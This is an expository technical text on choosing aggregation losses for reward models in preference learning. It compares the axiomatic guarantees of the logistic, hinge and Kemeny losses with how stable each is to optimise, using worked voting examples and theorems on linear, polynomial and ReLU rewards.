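# Choosing an aggregation loss for preference learning: axiomatic guarantees against stable optimisation

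## How a training loss combines the preferences of people who disagree

Preference learning trains an AI system on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into a chatbot. Annotators see a prompt with two responses and pick the one they prefer. Developers use these choices to fit a reward model, a function r that assigns each response a number called its reward, so that preferred responses get higher rewards. The developers then train the chatbot to produce responses with high rewards. Annotators can compare only a tiny part of what a language model could write, so the reward model is needed to extend their choices to the rest.

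Fitting r means minimising a loss. For a comparison in which an annotator preferred response a to response b, the standard choice is the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b)))). This loss is about 0.05 when the reward gap, r(a) - r(b), is 3, about 0.69 when the gap is zero, and about 3.05 when the gap is -3, meaning that r scores b above a. Training adjusts r to reduce the total loss over all comparisons. The formula comes from the Bradley-Terry model, in which a person picks a over b with probability 1/(1 + exp(-(r(a) - r(b)))). Under this model, the r with the lowest total loss is the one that makes the recorded choices most probable. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this interpretation makes annotators interchangeable. If two of them disagree, the model treats the disagreement as a mistake by one of them about something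 on which everybody fundamentally agrees.

Annotators sometimes disagree because one of them is wrong, for example about whether a program runs. But when they disagree about how blunt a reply about abortion should be, there may be no correct answer. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) argue in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that when people disagree because their values differ, it makes more sense to judge a method by how it treats the conflicting views than by how well it recovers a common truth.

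### Why this is a voting problem

A reward model gives each response a single score, which ranks the responses in a single order. When annotators disagree, that ranking favours some of them over others, whether or not anyone chose which. A voting rule is a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective preference, and social choice theory is the mathematical study of such rules. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) concludes that developers already aggregate preferences in an opaque way and should choose the method deliberately. In the paper's example, 23 voters rank three options, and three well-known voting methods (Borda count, instant runoff and ranked pairs) each put a different option first on the same ballots.

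No method of combining preferences has every desirable property, so choosing one means deciding which property to give up. Kenneth Arrow proved in the 1950s that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship meets all four of these conditions: the rule accepts any set of individual rankings, always returns a complete and consistent ranking, respects unanimous preferences, and orders any two options solely by how the voters order those two.

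*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) lists ways in which the analogy between preference learning and elections is imperfect. An election has a fixed slate, and theorists commonly assume that each voter ranks all of it, whereas annotators compare only a few of an unlimited number of possible responses, and different annotators may see different ones. An election produces a winner or a short list, but a reward model has to score responses that nobody has voted on. Dai and Fleisig therefore define the voting rule as the reward model itself, a function from the features of any response to a score. They also doubt that some classical requirements carry over, such as the requirement that a majority's first choice must win, because preference learning does not select a single winner.

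That doubt is weaker when a developer trains the chatbot hard against the reward model. Halpern and colleagues note that under strong optimisation even a small reward gap can shift a large amount of probability from one response to another, so which response ranks first matters a good deal. They also caution that a reward model with good aggregation properties may not produce a chatbot with those properties.

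### The loss as the voting rule

Call the annotators voters and the responses options, and write n(a,b) for the number of voters who prefer a to b. If every voter compares every pair, the total loss is

L(r) = Σ n(a,b) · ℓ(r(a) - r(b)),

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different options and ℓ is the loss on a single comparison. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, refer to this procedure as a loss-based voting rule. The votes go in, the r with the smallest total comes out, and sorting the options by r gives the collective ranking. The voters enter only through the counts n(a,b). The shape of ℓ determines how those counts trade off, for instance whether one lopsided victory can make up for a narrow defeat.

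An aggregation loss is a training loss on many people's comparisons, viewed as the rule that combines their preferences. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) extends this view to other learned systems that serve many people at once, such as auctions.

The outcome also depends on which reward functions r are allowed. With unrestricted rewards, r can assign any number to each option, so every ranking is possible. With linear rewards, r is a weighted sum of an option's features, and training adjusts only the weights. The linear case is an idealisation of practice in which the features stand for a language model's internal representation of a response, held fixed while a final layer learns to score it.

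Linear rewards cannot express many rankings, whatever people prefer. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, give a minimal case with three options and a single feature, whose values are 0, 1 and 2. A positive weight orders the options one way and a negative weight reverses the order, so a linear reward can express only two of the six possible rankings, and neither puts the middle option first. More features allow more rankings, but most rankings cannot be expressed once the options outnumber the features by more than one. Real reward models are well past that point, because they score far more responses than they have features.

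### Five votes, three rankings

Voting rules can pick different winners even with five voters and three options. Two voters rank A over B over C, and three rank C over A over B. All five prefer A to B, and C beats both A and B by 3 votes to 2. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) uses this example, with colours in place of letters, to show how RLHF can overrule a majority. The table adds up each option's vote margins over its two rivals, where a margin is the votes for the option minus the votes against it.

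| Option | Votes won | Votes lost | Net vote margin | Majorities won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 2 = 7 | 0 + 3 = 3 | +4 | 1 |
| C | 3 + 3 = 6 | 2 + 2 = 4 | +2 | 2 |
| B | 0 + 2 = 2 | 5 + 3 = 8 | -6 | 0 |

The Borda ranking orders the options by their average win rate against the others. A wins 70 per cent of its comparisons, C 60 per cent and B 20 per cent, so the Borda ranking is A, C, B. The Copeland ranking orders the options by how many others they beat by a majority of any size. C beats two, A beats one and B beats none, so the Copeland ranking is C, A, B.

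The Kemeny ranking is the one that contradicts the fewest of the voters' pairwise preferences. The order C, A, B contradicts four, because two voters prefer A to C and two prefer B to C. The Borda order A, C, B contradicts five, because three voters prefer C to A and two prefer B to C. A, B, C contradicts six, and the three orders that place B above A contradict at least nine each. The Kemeny ranking for this profile is therefore C, A, B, the same as the Copeland ranking.

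C does not obviously deserve to win. Three of the five voters like it best, but the other two like it least, while nobody puts A last. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as a rule that rewards broad acceptability and tends to pick the compromise, but they also report the long-standing complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones. The case against A is that it owes its high win rate to its 5-0 victory over B, an option that no voter puts first. Without B on the ballot, C beats A by 3-2 under any of the three rules. Maura-Rivero and colleagues present this as a failure of the condition in Arrow's theorem that the order of two options should depend only on how voters order those two.

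On the five votes, minimising the logistic loss ranks A first, with fitted rewards of about 1.55 for A, 1.24 for C and 0 for B. When rewards are unrestricted and every pair is compared equally often, minimising this loss always gives the Borda ranking. Halpern and colleagues trace the core of this result to Ernst Zermelo.

### What an acceptable ranking should satisfy

Social choice theorists write their requirements for a voting rule as axioms. The least demanding axiom relevant here is Pareto optimality, which requires the rule to rank a above b if everyone prefers a to b. In the five votes, the only unanimous preference is for A over B, and the Borda, Copeland and Kemeny rankings all put A above B.

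Hollender and Kraiczy argue for Pareto optimality when developers train a model on a short list of written principles. Each principle can then be treated as a voter that prefers whichever response fits it better. If the principles cover helpfulness and toxicity, violating Pareto optimality means giving the higher reward to a response that is both less helpful and more toxic. They concede that unanimity seems too rare among thousands of annotators for the axiom to be worth guaranteeing there.

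A Condorcet winner is an option that a majority prefers to every other option in pairwise comparisons. A rule is Condorcet consistent if it always ranks the Condorcet winner first when one exists. Borda is not Condorcet consistent, because C is the Condorcet winner in the five votes and Borda does not rank it first.

Pairwise majority consistency requires the output to be the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and the model can express it. For the five votes, that ranking is C, A, B. The condition that the model can express the ranking comes from Ge and colleagues, who found a profile of votes whose majority ranking no linear reward can produce. Hollender and Kraiczy leave this condition out of their definition, so a linear reward can fail their version merely because its features can't express the majority ranking.

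Some papers use the name "pairwise majority consistency" for the requirement about the winner alone. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, label a column of their comparison of losses "PMC", the usual abbreviation, but define it as selecting a Condorcet winner. The order C, B, A meets that definition because C is the Condorcet winner, but it places B above A when all five voters prefer A. A reader who took the label in its usual sense would wrongly assume that the guarantee covers every pair rather than only first place. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses the name in the usual sense and describes it as the stronger requirement.

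Pairwise majority consistency is stronger than Condorcet consistency only when some ranking matches every majority. Majorities can also form a cycle. If one voter ranks A over B over C, another B over C over A, and a third C over A over B, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No ranking agrees with all three majorities, so pairwise majority consistency imposes no requirement. But if a fourth option beats each of A, B and C, it is a Condorcet winner, and Condorcet consistency still requires it to come first. Nasipuri and colleagues' first method for enforcing the axioms drops every majority constraint when it finds a cycle, so it satisfies pairwise majority consistency but not Condorcet consistency.

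It is hard to say how often circles occur in real annotation data. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that the probability of a circle approaches one as the pool of annotators grows. That can hold only under particular assumptions about how opinions vary, because a large sample from a population in which 60 per cent share the same ranking will almost never contain a circle.

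### Four meanings of stable optimisation

The usual argument for the logistic loss is that it trains well. An and colleagues therefore frame the choice of a loss as a tradeoff between axiomatic guarantees and "optimization stability". That phrase can refer to at least four properties, and a loss may have some of them without the others.

Convexity makes a loss easier to optimise. A function is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Any local minimum of such a function is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps stepping downhill cannot get stuck at a worse one. Ge and colleagues concentrate on convex losses for this reason. The total logistic loss is convex in the rewards themselves and, for linear rewards, in the weights. It is generally not convex in the weights of a deep neural network, because r depends on those weights nonlinearly.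 When developers train a reward model end to end, a convex ℓ therefore helps but does not guarantee that training reaches the lowest loss.

A convex loss may have no minimum at finite rewards. For example, if the data contain a single pair and all voters prefer a to b, the logistic loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, so no finite gap is best. If a share p of the voters prefers a, with p strictly between 0 and 1, An and colleagues show that the best gap for that pair alone is proportional to log(p/(1 - p)). For the standard logistic loss, this gives a gap of 0.41 for a 3-2 split. Without a finite minimum, the rewards grow until something outside the loss stops them, such as a penalty on large weights or the end of the training run. Ge and colleagues handle this in their theory by accepting any ranking whose loss can come arbitrarily close to the lowest possible value.

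Disagreement on other pairs can also limit a gap that would otherwise grow without bound. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that when voters split on a pair, the total loss contains a term for each direction, so a large gap either way makes the loss large. In the five-vote example, all the voters prefer A to B, yet the gap between A and B settles at 1.55. That gap is the sum of the gaps from A to C and from C to B, so it can't grow unless at least one of them grows too, and the voters are divided 3-2 on both of those pairs.

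The third property is a usable gradient. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts r in proportion to the slope of the loss, so it makes no adjustment where the slope is zero. The slope of the logistic loss is close to -1 when a pair is badly in the wrong order and approaches zero only when the order is right by a wide gap. The Kemeny count adds 1 for each vote the ranking contradicts, so it is flat except where two options swap places. A reward model that starts from the order A, C, B has five disagreements, and any small change in its rewards leaves it with five. The slope there is zero, even though C, A, B is one swap away and has only four. The count does have a finite minimum, reached by every r that puts C above A and A above B, but it is not convex and has no usable gradient.

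Finally, a developer may want an output that changes little when a few votes change. If one of the three voters who put C first switches to A, B, C, majorities of 3-2 prefer A to C and B to C. Copeland and Kemeny then both return A, B, C, which moves C from first place to last. The Borda order stays at A, C, B, with 8, 4 and 3 comparisons won. But any rule that responds to votes, including Borda, will sometimes change its output when a single vote changes. If, starting again from the original votes, one of the two voters who put A first switches to C, A, B, then C wins 8 comparisons to A's 6 and takes first place under Borda.

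The logistic loss and the Copeland rule differ mainly in how the scores behind their rankings respond to a single voter. In a large electorate, one voter changes each win rate only slightly, so the rewards that the logistic loss assigns also change only slightly. A Copeland score stays the same until the majority in a pairwise comparison flips, and then it jumps.

A developer may have to give up some of these four properties to satisfy an axiom. Pairwise majority consistency can make a rule sensitive to a single vote, since a rule that satisfies it had to reverse two pairs when that one voter left C. It is less clear whether satisfying the axiom also means giving up convexity, a finite minimum or a usable gradient, and the answer differs between unrestricted and linear rewards.

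## Convex losses and the axioms they break

### The logistic loss and the Borda ranking

Suppose that rewards are unrestricted and that each of n voters compares every pair of options. Write σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(-x)) for the sigmoid function, so that σ(r(a) - r(b)) is the share of voters who prefer a to b according to the Bradley-Terry model. The total logistic loss is convex in the rewards, so it reaches its lowest value wherever its slope with respect to every reward is zero. Each comparison that a wins against b adds σ(r(a) - r(b)) - 1 to the slope in r(a), and each one that a loses adds σ(r(a) - r(b)). Summing over all voters and rivals, setting the result to zero and dividing by n gives one equation for each option a:

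Σ σ(r(a) - r(b)) = Σ n(a,b)/n,

where both sums run over every option b other than a. The right side is a's total win rate, the sum of its vote shares against its rivals. The left side is the total that the model predicts. At the optimum, the model therefore gets every option's total right, even if it gets individual pairs wrong.

Adding σ(r(a) - r(a)), which is 1/2, to both sides turns the left side into F(r(a)), where F(t) is the sum of σ(t - r(c)) over all options c, including a. F is the same function for every option and always rises with t, so an option with a higher total win rate must have a higher reward. Every option has the same number of rivals, so the rewards also order the options by average win rate, which gives the Borda ranking.

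Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove this result for data with "hidden context", which is anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. Their theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and unrestricted rewards. They also add a penalty on squared rewards, because the loss alone may have no finite minimum. With this penalty, the left side of the equation gains a positive multiple of r(a) and still rises with r(a), so the ranking remains the Borda ranking. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) with similar results.

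Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, show when the penalty is unnecessary. If voters have compared every pair, the loss has a finite minimum exactly when a chain of recorded wins leads from each option to every other. The five votes from earlier (two for A over B over C, three for C over A over B) meet this condition because all five voters rank A over B, two rank B over C, and three rank C over A.

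The total win rates in this example are 1.4 for A, 1.2 for C and 0.4 for B. Only reward gaps matter, so we can shift the earlier fitted rewards to put C at 0, which leaves A at about 0.31 and B at -1.24. The table compares the votes with the model's predictions at these rewards.

| Comparison | Voters who prefer the first option | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 40% | 58% |
| C over B | 60% | 78% |
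| A over B | 100% | 82% |

The model predicts that 58 per cent of voters prefer A to C, when 60 per cent prefer C to A. It overstates A's share against C by about 18 points and understates A's share against B by the same amount, so A's total is correct. It cannot match all three shares, because the reward gap between A and B must equal the gap between A and C plus the gap between C and B. Fitting the unanimous preference for A over B widens the gap between them, which raises A above C and pushes B further below C. Minimising the logistic loss therefore ranks A above C, against the majority, even though the loss per voter at this optimum (1.679) is only about one per cent lower than with the best rewards that put A level with C (1.694).

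This outcome also depends on how often the developers sample each pair. If they collect comparisons of A and B less than a third as often as comparisons of the other two pairs, the same loss puts C first, even though the voters' preferences haven't changed. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that, for the Bradley-Terry model and many related ones, adding comparisons in which a beats b raises a's reward relative to every other option, including those not compared. Each additional win over B therefore helps A against C, which explains why sampling A and B less often favours C.

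Annotators can exploit this as well. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that people whose comparisons feed into a Borda ranking can gain by misreporting their preferences. If two of the three voters who put C first falsely rank A last, below B, A wins only 5 comparisons to C's 6, and C moves into first place. These voters lie only about the order of A and B, which matters less to them than C winning.

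The Borda ranking can also differ from the ranking by average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most of them prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. This harms low-income students much more than it helps the majority. Comparisons record which answer a person prefers but not by how much, so a different loss on the same comparisons could not reliably correct this. If people instead rated how much each answer benefited them, fitting those ratings by least squares would recover the average benefit.

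### Unrestricted rewards keep Pareto optimality

The logistic loss satisfies Pareto optimality when rewards are unrestricted and voters compare all pairs equally often. If every voter ranks a above b, then in each voter's ranking a beats b and every option that b beats. So a has a higher total win rate than b, and therefore a higher reward.

Noothigattu and colleagues prove a more general result with a different argument. Suppose that every voter prefers a to b but the trained rewards put b higher. Exchanging these two rewards, and no others, lowers the loss on the pair itself. The loss on comparisons with a third option x cannot rise, because everyone who prefers b to x also prefers a to x, so a wins at least as many of these comparisons as b does. The total loss therefore falls, so the original rewards were not optimal.

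This argument works for any loss that falls as the reward gap grows in favour of the preferred option, even if the loss is not convex or logistic. One example is the loss of the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which replaces the sigmoid with the cumulative normal distribution. Noothigattu and colleagues also allow some pairs to have more comparisons than others, as long as a has the better record against b and against every other option.

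The loss violates pairwise majority consistency, however. In the earlier five-vote example, it returns A, C, B although the majority ranking is C, A, B. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that a broad class of probabilistic models fails in this way. They see this as a trade-off in which the fitted ranking matches a strong preference on one pair but goes against a majority preference on another. They do not regard their counterexamples as pathological, though they suggest that such models may be unsuitable where majorities ought to prevail.

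### What changes with linear rewards

The exchange argument requires swapping two rewards without changing any others, which linear rewards do not generally allow. Changing the weights to raise one option's reward also changes the reward of every other option with related features, and the loss on those options may rise by more than the loss on the unanimous pair falls. The logistic loss can then violate Pareto optimality too.

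Ge and colleagues prove that this affects many losses besides the logistic loss. Their Theorem 3.1 shows that, with linear rewards, any nonnegative loss ℓ violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency on some profile of votes if it meets two conditions. First, ℓ must be lower at some reward gap than at a gap of zero. Second, ℓ must be either strictly convex (convex with no straight stretches), or convex and never rising as the gap grows in the preferred direction. The logistic and exponential losses meet both conditions, as does the hinge loss, which falls linearly to zero at a set gap and stays there. The first condition excludes losses for which giving every option the same reward is already optimal, since equal rewards are compatible with any ranking.

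For each voter in the proof, some linear reward can express that voter's ranking exactly. This includes the ranking that most voters hold, which makes the theorem more surprising than it would be if linear rewards could not express what the voters wanted.

The construction starts with three options that have two features each: a at (2, 1), b at (1, 1) and c at (0, 0). With weights w1 and w2, their rewards are 2·w1 + w2, w1 + w2 and 0. A share p of the voters, more than half, ranks a over b over c, and the rest rank them in reverse. Two weights are enough to give a and b any rewards, so the linear restriction has no effect yet. The logistic loss puts b exactly halfway between a and c, which requires w2 to be zero. If p is two thirds, the best weights are about (0.47, 0).

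Ge and colleagues then add a near-copy of each option. The copies a' and b' are lower than a and b on the first feature by a small amount ε. The copy c' lies at (-ε, δε), where δ is between 0 and 1, so it has a little less of the first feature than c and a little more of the second. The larger group now ranks a, a', b, b', c', c, and the smaller group ranks c', c, b', b, a', a. The groups disagree about every pair except c' and c, where all voters prefer c'.

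The six options form 15 pairs. Twelve join options from different original positions, and these repeat the original three-option problem four times. The other three each join an option and its copy. The two have almost the same features, so any moderate weights give them almost equal rewards, and these pairs' part of the loss hardly changes. For a small enough ε, the optimal weights therefore stay close to (0.47, 0). Those weights give c' a reward of about -0.47ε and c a reward of 0, so the trained reward model ranks c above c' although every voter prefers c'. This breaks Pareto optimality. It also breaks pairwise majority consistency, because the output differs from the larger group's ranking, which is the majority ranking on every pair.

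For losses such as the hinge loss, the three-option problem may have many optimal solutions. Ge and colleagues choose p so that w1 is positive in all of them, and then choose δ small enough that c' scores below c in each one.

Nasipuri and colleagues report that Ge and colleagues' proof contains an incorrect weight vector and that the theorem holds once it is corrected. The vector is meant to show that a linear reward can express the larger group's ranking. Ge and colleagues use the weights (1, 1), but when δ is below 1 these give c' a negative reward and so rank it below c. The weights (δ/2, 1) produce the intended ranking, and the rest of the construction does not need to change.

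*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) simulates a version of the example with δ = 2, a value at which the weights (1, 1) do rank c' above c. With 2,000 sampled comparisons per pair, the linear logistic fit violated both axioms in all 30 runs. In this example, the violations would not matter to a developer who only cares about the highest-scoring response, because the fit still ranked a first, as did a rule that Ge and colleagues designed to satisfy both axioms. The less satisfied group was therefore equally badly off with the top option under either method. The reversed pair is at the bottom of the larger group's ranking, and its two options are nearly identical.

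Nasipuri and colleagues measured such reversals on real opinions, using data from an experiment in which each member of a five-person group ranked four statements that a language model had written about a discussion question. They sampled 500 of these group rankings and represented each statement, together with its question, by 768 numbers from a standard sentence-embedding model. A linear reward fitted with the logistic loss reversed 2.24 per cent of the unanimous pairs and 22.71 per cent of the pairs with a non-unanimous majority.

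Unrestricted rewards would probably still reverse some majority preferences, because the Borda ranking can overrule majorities. But they would not reverse any unanimous preferences. Each group compared all four of its statements with one another, so unrestricted rewards would reproduce that group's Borda ranking, which respects unanimity. The features cannot explain all the reversals either, since a linear reward that Nasipuri and colleagues fitted with explicit axiom constraints reversed only 0.44 per cent of the unanimous pairs and 1.72 per cent of the majority pairs. All these rates refer to the pairs used for fitting, so they measure how well each reward matches the recorded votes rather than how well it would do on new statements.

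### Spending a limited budget of weight

Hollender and Kraiczy explain the cause with a single-voter example, which rules out disagreement between voters. The options are a at (1, 0), b at (0, 0) and c at (-δ, δ), and the voter's own weights are (ε, 1), where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1 and δ is much smaller. With ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the voter values a at 0.5, c at 0.05 and b at 0, and so ranks a over c over b.

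If the reward model's weight vector must have length 1, only its direction can vary. The table gives the logistic loss of three directions on each of the voter's three preferences.

| Direction of the weights | a over b | a over c | c over b | Total loss | Resulting order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.313 | 0.287 | 0.744 | 1.345 | a, b, c |
| 45 degrees, halfway to (0, 1) | 0.401 | 0.401 | 0.693 | 1.495 | a, then b and c tied |
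| The voter's own | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.671 | 1.677 | a, c, b |

The reward model orders b and c correctly only if its weight vector is more than 45 degrees from (1, 0), towards the second feature. The loss is 1.345 at (1, 0) and 1.495 at 45 degrees, and it is lowest about 3 degrees from (1, 0). Training therefore ranks b above c, although the only voter prefers c to b. The voter's own weights order all three pairs correctly but have the highest loss in the table.

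This happens because the loss depends on the size of each reward gap as well as its sign. With weights of length 1, the gap between two options can be no larger than the distance between their features. That distance is 1 for a and b but only 0.14 for b and c. Ordering b and c correctly can lower their loss from 0.693, its value at a tie, to 0.625 at best, whereas ordering a and b correctly can lower theirs to 0.313. The comparison of a and c also points in almost the same direction as that of a and b, so the same weights work well for both. Hollender and Kraiczy describe the limited length of the weight vector as a budget. Comparisons between options that are far apart, or in directions that occur often in the data, have more influence on how training allocates it.

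The length limit forces a choice between the pairs. Without it, lengthening the weights in the voter's own direction would widen all three gaps at once and bring the loss as close to zero as one likes, which only weights that order every pair correctly can do.

Disagreement among voters similarly limits the length of the weight vector, even without an explicit rule, because large gaps on disputed pairs raise the loss. If the disputed comparisons together cover all directions in the feature space, the weights cannot grow in any direction without raising the loss. In Ge and colleagues' example, the two groups' disagreement over a, b and c keeps the weights near (0.47, 0). The options c and c' are so close together that the voters' unanimous preference between them barely moves the weights.

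A budget alone does not cause a violation when the model can set all the reward gaps freely. Two weights can produce any reward gaps among three options that do not lie on a line. Pareto optimality then holds, as it does with unrestricted rewards, if voters compare every pair and the logistic loss has a finite minimum. With a fourth option in the same plane, the rewards of the first three determine its reward. Hollender and Kraiczy show that four options are enough for a violation by copying one point, whereas Ge and colleagues copy three.

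The explanation suggests changing the comparisons as well as the loss. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that comparisons of equal length, spread evenly over all directions, restore Pareto optimality for linear rewards, but not pairwise majority consistency. In Ge and colleagues' analysis, training on majority labels guarantees pairwise majority consistency but not Pareto optimality.

### More flexible reward models

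Making the reward model nonlinear does not necessarily remove the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy first test polynomial rewards, which can include squares, products and higher powers of the features up to some degree d. They assume a loss that is strictly convex, bounded below and differentiable, and whose slope at a gap of zero favours the correct order. The logistic loss meets these conditions, but the hinge loss does not because it consists of straight lines. For every fixed d, they construct votes on which a loss that meets the conditions violates both Pareto optimality and pairwise majority consistency, even though each voter's preferences are linear.

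The example has two features, x and y. Two thirds of the voters always prefer the option with more x, and one third always prefer the option with more y. Across almost all the options, y falls by more than x rises, so the reward function -x - y increases with x and ranks these options as the majority does. The options are positioned so that this function also gives them exactly the values that minimise the loss. Placing d + 1 options on each of d parallel lines ensures that no other polynomial of degree d or lower does as well.

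Training therefore produces a reward that falls with both features, although every voter wants more of one and no voter objects to more of the other. In the unanimous pair, one option lies at (0, 0) and the other at (δ, δ), with slightly more of each feature. Every voter prefers the second, but for a small enough δ the best polynomial is close enough to -x - y to rank the first higher.

This construction uses d(d + 1) + 2 options, which is 4 for linear rewards, 8 for quadratic ones and 112 for polynomials of degree 10. For any particular set of options, a polynomial of high enough degree can assign any reward to each option, and Pareto optimality then holds for that set. But by the theorem, no degree chosen in advance is high enough for every set. Even a model flexible enough to match every unanimous preference in its training data is not guaranteed to match one between responses outside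 that data.

Hollender and Kraiczy show that, under the same conditions on the loss, Pareto optimality also fails for small neural networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit's output is zero until a weighted sum of the features crosses a threshold, and then increases linearly. For every width of two or more units, there is a finite bound on the parameters such that the best network within it can reverse a unanimous preference. The abstract of the paper's earlier version, presented at ICLR 2026, includes only the polynomial result.

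The proof relies on a ReLU network of this kind being linear within each of a limited number of regions. Two hidden units divide the plane into at most four regions. The construction places 12 options in each of two bands, so at least three options in each band must share a region. No three options lie on a line, so matching the rewards of those three fixes the network's formula throughout their region. The two bands require different slopes, and a network that fits both cannot change slope again around the unanimous pair, so it still slopes the wrong way there. The full example has 27 options for a width of two, and the number grows roughly with the cube of the width.

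Both results concern the reward function that minimises the loss on carefully positioned options. They rule out a guarantee for reward models of a fixed size, but they do not show how often a trained network reverses a unanimous preference. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the failure extends to deeper networks and to transformers.

A non-convex loss can still violate Pareto optimality when rewards are restricted. The Kemeny rule, which minimises a non-convex count of contradicted votes, satisfies Pareto optimality with unrestricted rewards. Ge and colleagues show that it can violate the axiom when it must choose a ranking that a linear reward can express.

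## Why majority-based rules are hard to optimise

### A loss made of steps

The Kemeny rule is also a loss-based rule. Let each comparison cost 1 if the rewards contradict it and 0 if they agree with it. The total loss is then

K(r) = Σ n(a,b) · 1[r(a) < r(b)],

where 1[r(a) < r(b)] equals 1 if r puts b above a, and 0 otherwise. This total is the number of pairwise preferences that the ranking contradicts, so rewards that minimise it sort the options into a Kemeny ranking.

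This loss needs a convention for ties. *Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2025) starts from it to rank AI systems by their results across many tasks, and assigns zero loss to a tie. Taken literally, the paper's formula reaches its minimum of zero when every option has the same reward. Adding half a vote to the loss for each vote on a tied pair prevents this.

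The five votes from earlier (two for A over B over C, three for C over A over B) show the shape of K. The table keeps r(A) at 1 and r(B) at 0 while raising r(C).

| r(C) | Order | Contradicted votes | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0 | A, B, C | 3 for C over A, 3 for C over B | 6 |
| Between 0 and 1 | A, C, B | 3 for C over A, 2 for B over C | 5 |
| Above 1 | C, A, B | 2 for A over C, 2 for B over C | 4 |

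K jumps when r(C) is 0 or 1, where C's reward equals another option's, and is constant everywhere else. Its gradient is therefore zero wherever it exists, even at r(C) = 0.99, where a slightly higher reward would give the better ranking. The same is true for a neural network, because a small change in its weights leaves K unchanged unless two rewards cross.

The flat stretches also follow from Condorcet's model of voting, in which each voter orders any pair correctly with the same probability, above one half. Lanctot and colleagues recall that the Kemeny ranking is the most probable true ranking under this model. Only the order of the rewards matters in the model, so moving two rewards apart without changing their order doesn't change how probable the votes are. In the Bradley-Terry model, the size of the gap also matters, because voters agree more often about options whose rewards are further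 apart.

### When the votes change

Kemeny has two kinds of jump, which are easy to confuse. K jumps when the rewards cross and the votes stay the same. The minimising ranking can also jump when the votes change, although for fixed rewards K changes gradually with the votes because each voter adds at most one unit per pair.

Suppose one of the three voters who rank C over A over B swaps C and A. Then A beats C by 3 to 2, so A's Copeland score rises from 1 to 2 and C's falls from 2 to 1. The Kemeny ranking changes from C, A, B to A, C, B. In a large electorate with the same proportions, such swaps can happen gradually.

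| Share preferring C to A | Copeland scores of A and C | Kemeny ranking | Logistic reward gap, A minus C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 and 2 | C, A, B | 0.31 |
| 50.1% | 1 and 2 | C, A, B | 0.62 |
| 49.9% | 2 and 1 | A, C, B | 0.63 |
| 40% | 2 and 1 | A, C, B | 0.97 |

The Copeland scores stay the same between the first two rows, even though a tenth of the voters change their minds, but they swap between the next two rows, where only one voter in 500 does. Ge and colleagues use the standard name C1 for rules such as Copeland, whose output depends only on which option wins each pair. Kemeny also uses the size of the majorities, but that makes no difference on these votes.

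The rewards can sometimes change smoothly even when the ranking jumps. In this example, a developer could set r(C) - r(A) equal to the vote margin between C and A and keep B below both. The smoothly changing rewards would then always sort into the Kemeny ranking. This is no longer possible once majorities form a cycle. Suppose that, of five new voters, one ranks A over B over C, two rank B over C over A, and two rank C over A over B. A beats B by 3 to 2, B beats C by 3 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 1. The next table orders all six rankings so that swapping two neighbours turns each ranking into the next, and the last into the first.

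| Ranking | Votes contradicted |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 8 |
| B, A, C | 9 |
| B, C, A | 6 |
| C, B, A | 7 |
| C, A, B | 6 |
| A, C, B | 9 |

The rankings B, C, A and C, A, B tie for the lowest count. Slightly enlarging the second group of voters makes B, C, A the only Kemeny ranking, and slightly enlarging the third makes C, A, B the only one. As the electorate shifts from the first case to the second, B must move from first place to last while C stays above A. If the rewards changed continuously, B would fall below C before it fell below A, and for a while the order would be C, B, A. That order is never a Kemeny ranking in these electorates, so the rewards have to jump.

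*On ranking via sorting by estimated expected utility* (Calauzènes and Usunier, 2020) proves a general version of this. The paper is about search engines, where a scoring function scores the results for a query, much as a reward model scores the responses to a prompt. For some ranking objectives, including the count of contradicted preferences, there are cases where people's opinions vary continuously with the input but every optimal scoring function is discontinuous. A neural network with ordinary activation functions computes a continuous function, so it can only approximate such a jump with a very steep slope.

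### Why a better optimiser is not enough

A search that doesn't use gradients avoids the flat stretches. It can start from any ranking and swap neighbours whenever that lowers the count. On the original five votes, a single swap takes it from A, C, B to the Kemeny ranking. The search always reaches the Kemeny ranking when some ranking agrees with every majority, because any other ranking has two neighbours in the wrong order, and swapping them lowers the count.

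When majority preferences form a cycle, the search can stop too early. In the table above, the ranking A, B, C contradicts eight votes and both neighbouring rankings contradict nine, so no single swap improves it, even though two other rankings contradict only six each.

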